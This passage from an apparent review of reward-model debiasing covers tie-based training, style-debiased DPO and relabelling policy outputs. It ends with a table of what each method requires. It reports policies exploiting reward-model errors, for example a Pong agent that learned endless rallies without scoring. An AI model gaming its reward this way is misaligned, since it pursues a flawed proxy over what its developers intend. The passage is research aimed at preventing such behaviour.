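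In a follow-up study, *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) examined which ties to use. They showed that a tie has no effect if the model already gives both outputs the same score, and that its effect grows with the gap between the scores. They therefore trained a model on ordinary comparisons first and then picked the ties with the largest gaps. In a hotel task with reversed correlations, 500 ties chosen this way gave 92.1% accuracy, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ones. In a task where safe responses usually contained more emojis during training, accuracy was 68.4% with the chosen ties and 59.3% with random ones.

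This selection rule could pick the wrong pairs from ordinary data. A reasonably good model gives unequal scores to outputs of unequal quality, so many of the pairs with the largest score gaps would not be ties. The researchers avoided this by building the ties themselves, for instance by deleting the emojis from a safe response, and they acknowledge that making reliable ties for natural data is an open problem.

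*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) always labels the output with the less favoured style as preferred in a tie, rather than choosing at random. It weights these pairs so that the average style difference over all the data is zero. This cancels the favoured style's direct advantage in the ordinary comparisons, which random labels would leave in place. But the developer must know which style the data favour and by how much, and the correlation between style and factual accuracy can still produce a spurious weight. Too much training on these pairs could also teach the model to avoid the style, whereas randomly labelled ties no longer change the spurious weight once it reaches zero.

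### Labelling what the policy does

If a policy exploits the reward model's errors outside the training data, an obvious response is to label the policy's new behaviour and retrain the reward model. Tien and colleagues tried this with their simulated robots. They trained a reward and a policy as before, recorded ten attempts by the policy, and had the program compare them with each other and with all the original attempts. They added the new comparisons to the data, trained the reward network and the policy further, and repeated the cycle 50 times. The reward network's test error stayed very low, but the policy still performed poorly by the true reward.

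The researchers call this a preliminary exploration, and it doesn't show why the labels failed to help. The labels were accurate, since they came from the true reward, but ten attempts per round may have been too few to change a reward network that had already learned from thousands of other comparisons.

Collecting new labels during training has worked in other experiments too. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, agents did worse when all the comparisons came from the start of training. In the video game Pong, an agent trained that way sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which led to endless rallies. Rentschler and Roberts also stabilized training without retraining their evaluator, by giving it some true answers.

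Repeated labelling can correct a reward model that extrapolates badly, but not a bias that the raters themselves share.

### What developers must know in advance

| Method | What it requires | Can it correct a feature nobody has named? |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement penalty | A detector for agreement, and knowledge of which users are wrong | No |
| Length penalty | A suitable penalty strength | No |
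| Removing a direction | Matched examples with and without the feature | No |
| Randomly labelled ties | Pairs of truly equal quality | Yes, if the pairs differ in it |
| Ties labelled against the bias | Equal pairs, and the direction and size of the bias | No |
| Labelling the policy's behaviour | Reliable judgements of new outputs throughout training | Yes, once the policy exploits it and the judges notice |

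Developers can build ties before they train a policy, when they may not yet know which features it will exploit. They can add a penalty or remove a direction later, once they see a trained policy exploit a feature such as length, without collecting new preference data. Labels on the policy's behaviour take the most work, because someone has to keep producing them for as long as the policy keeps changing.
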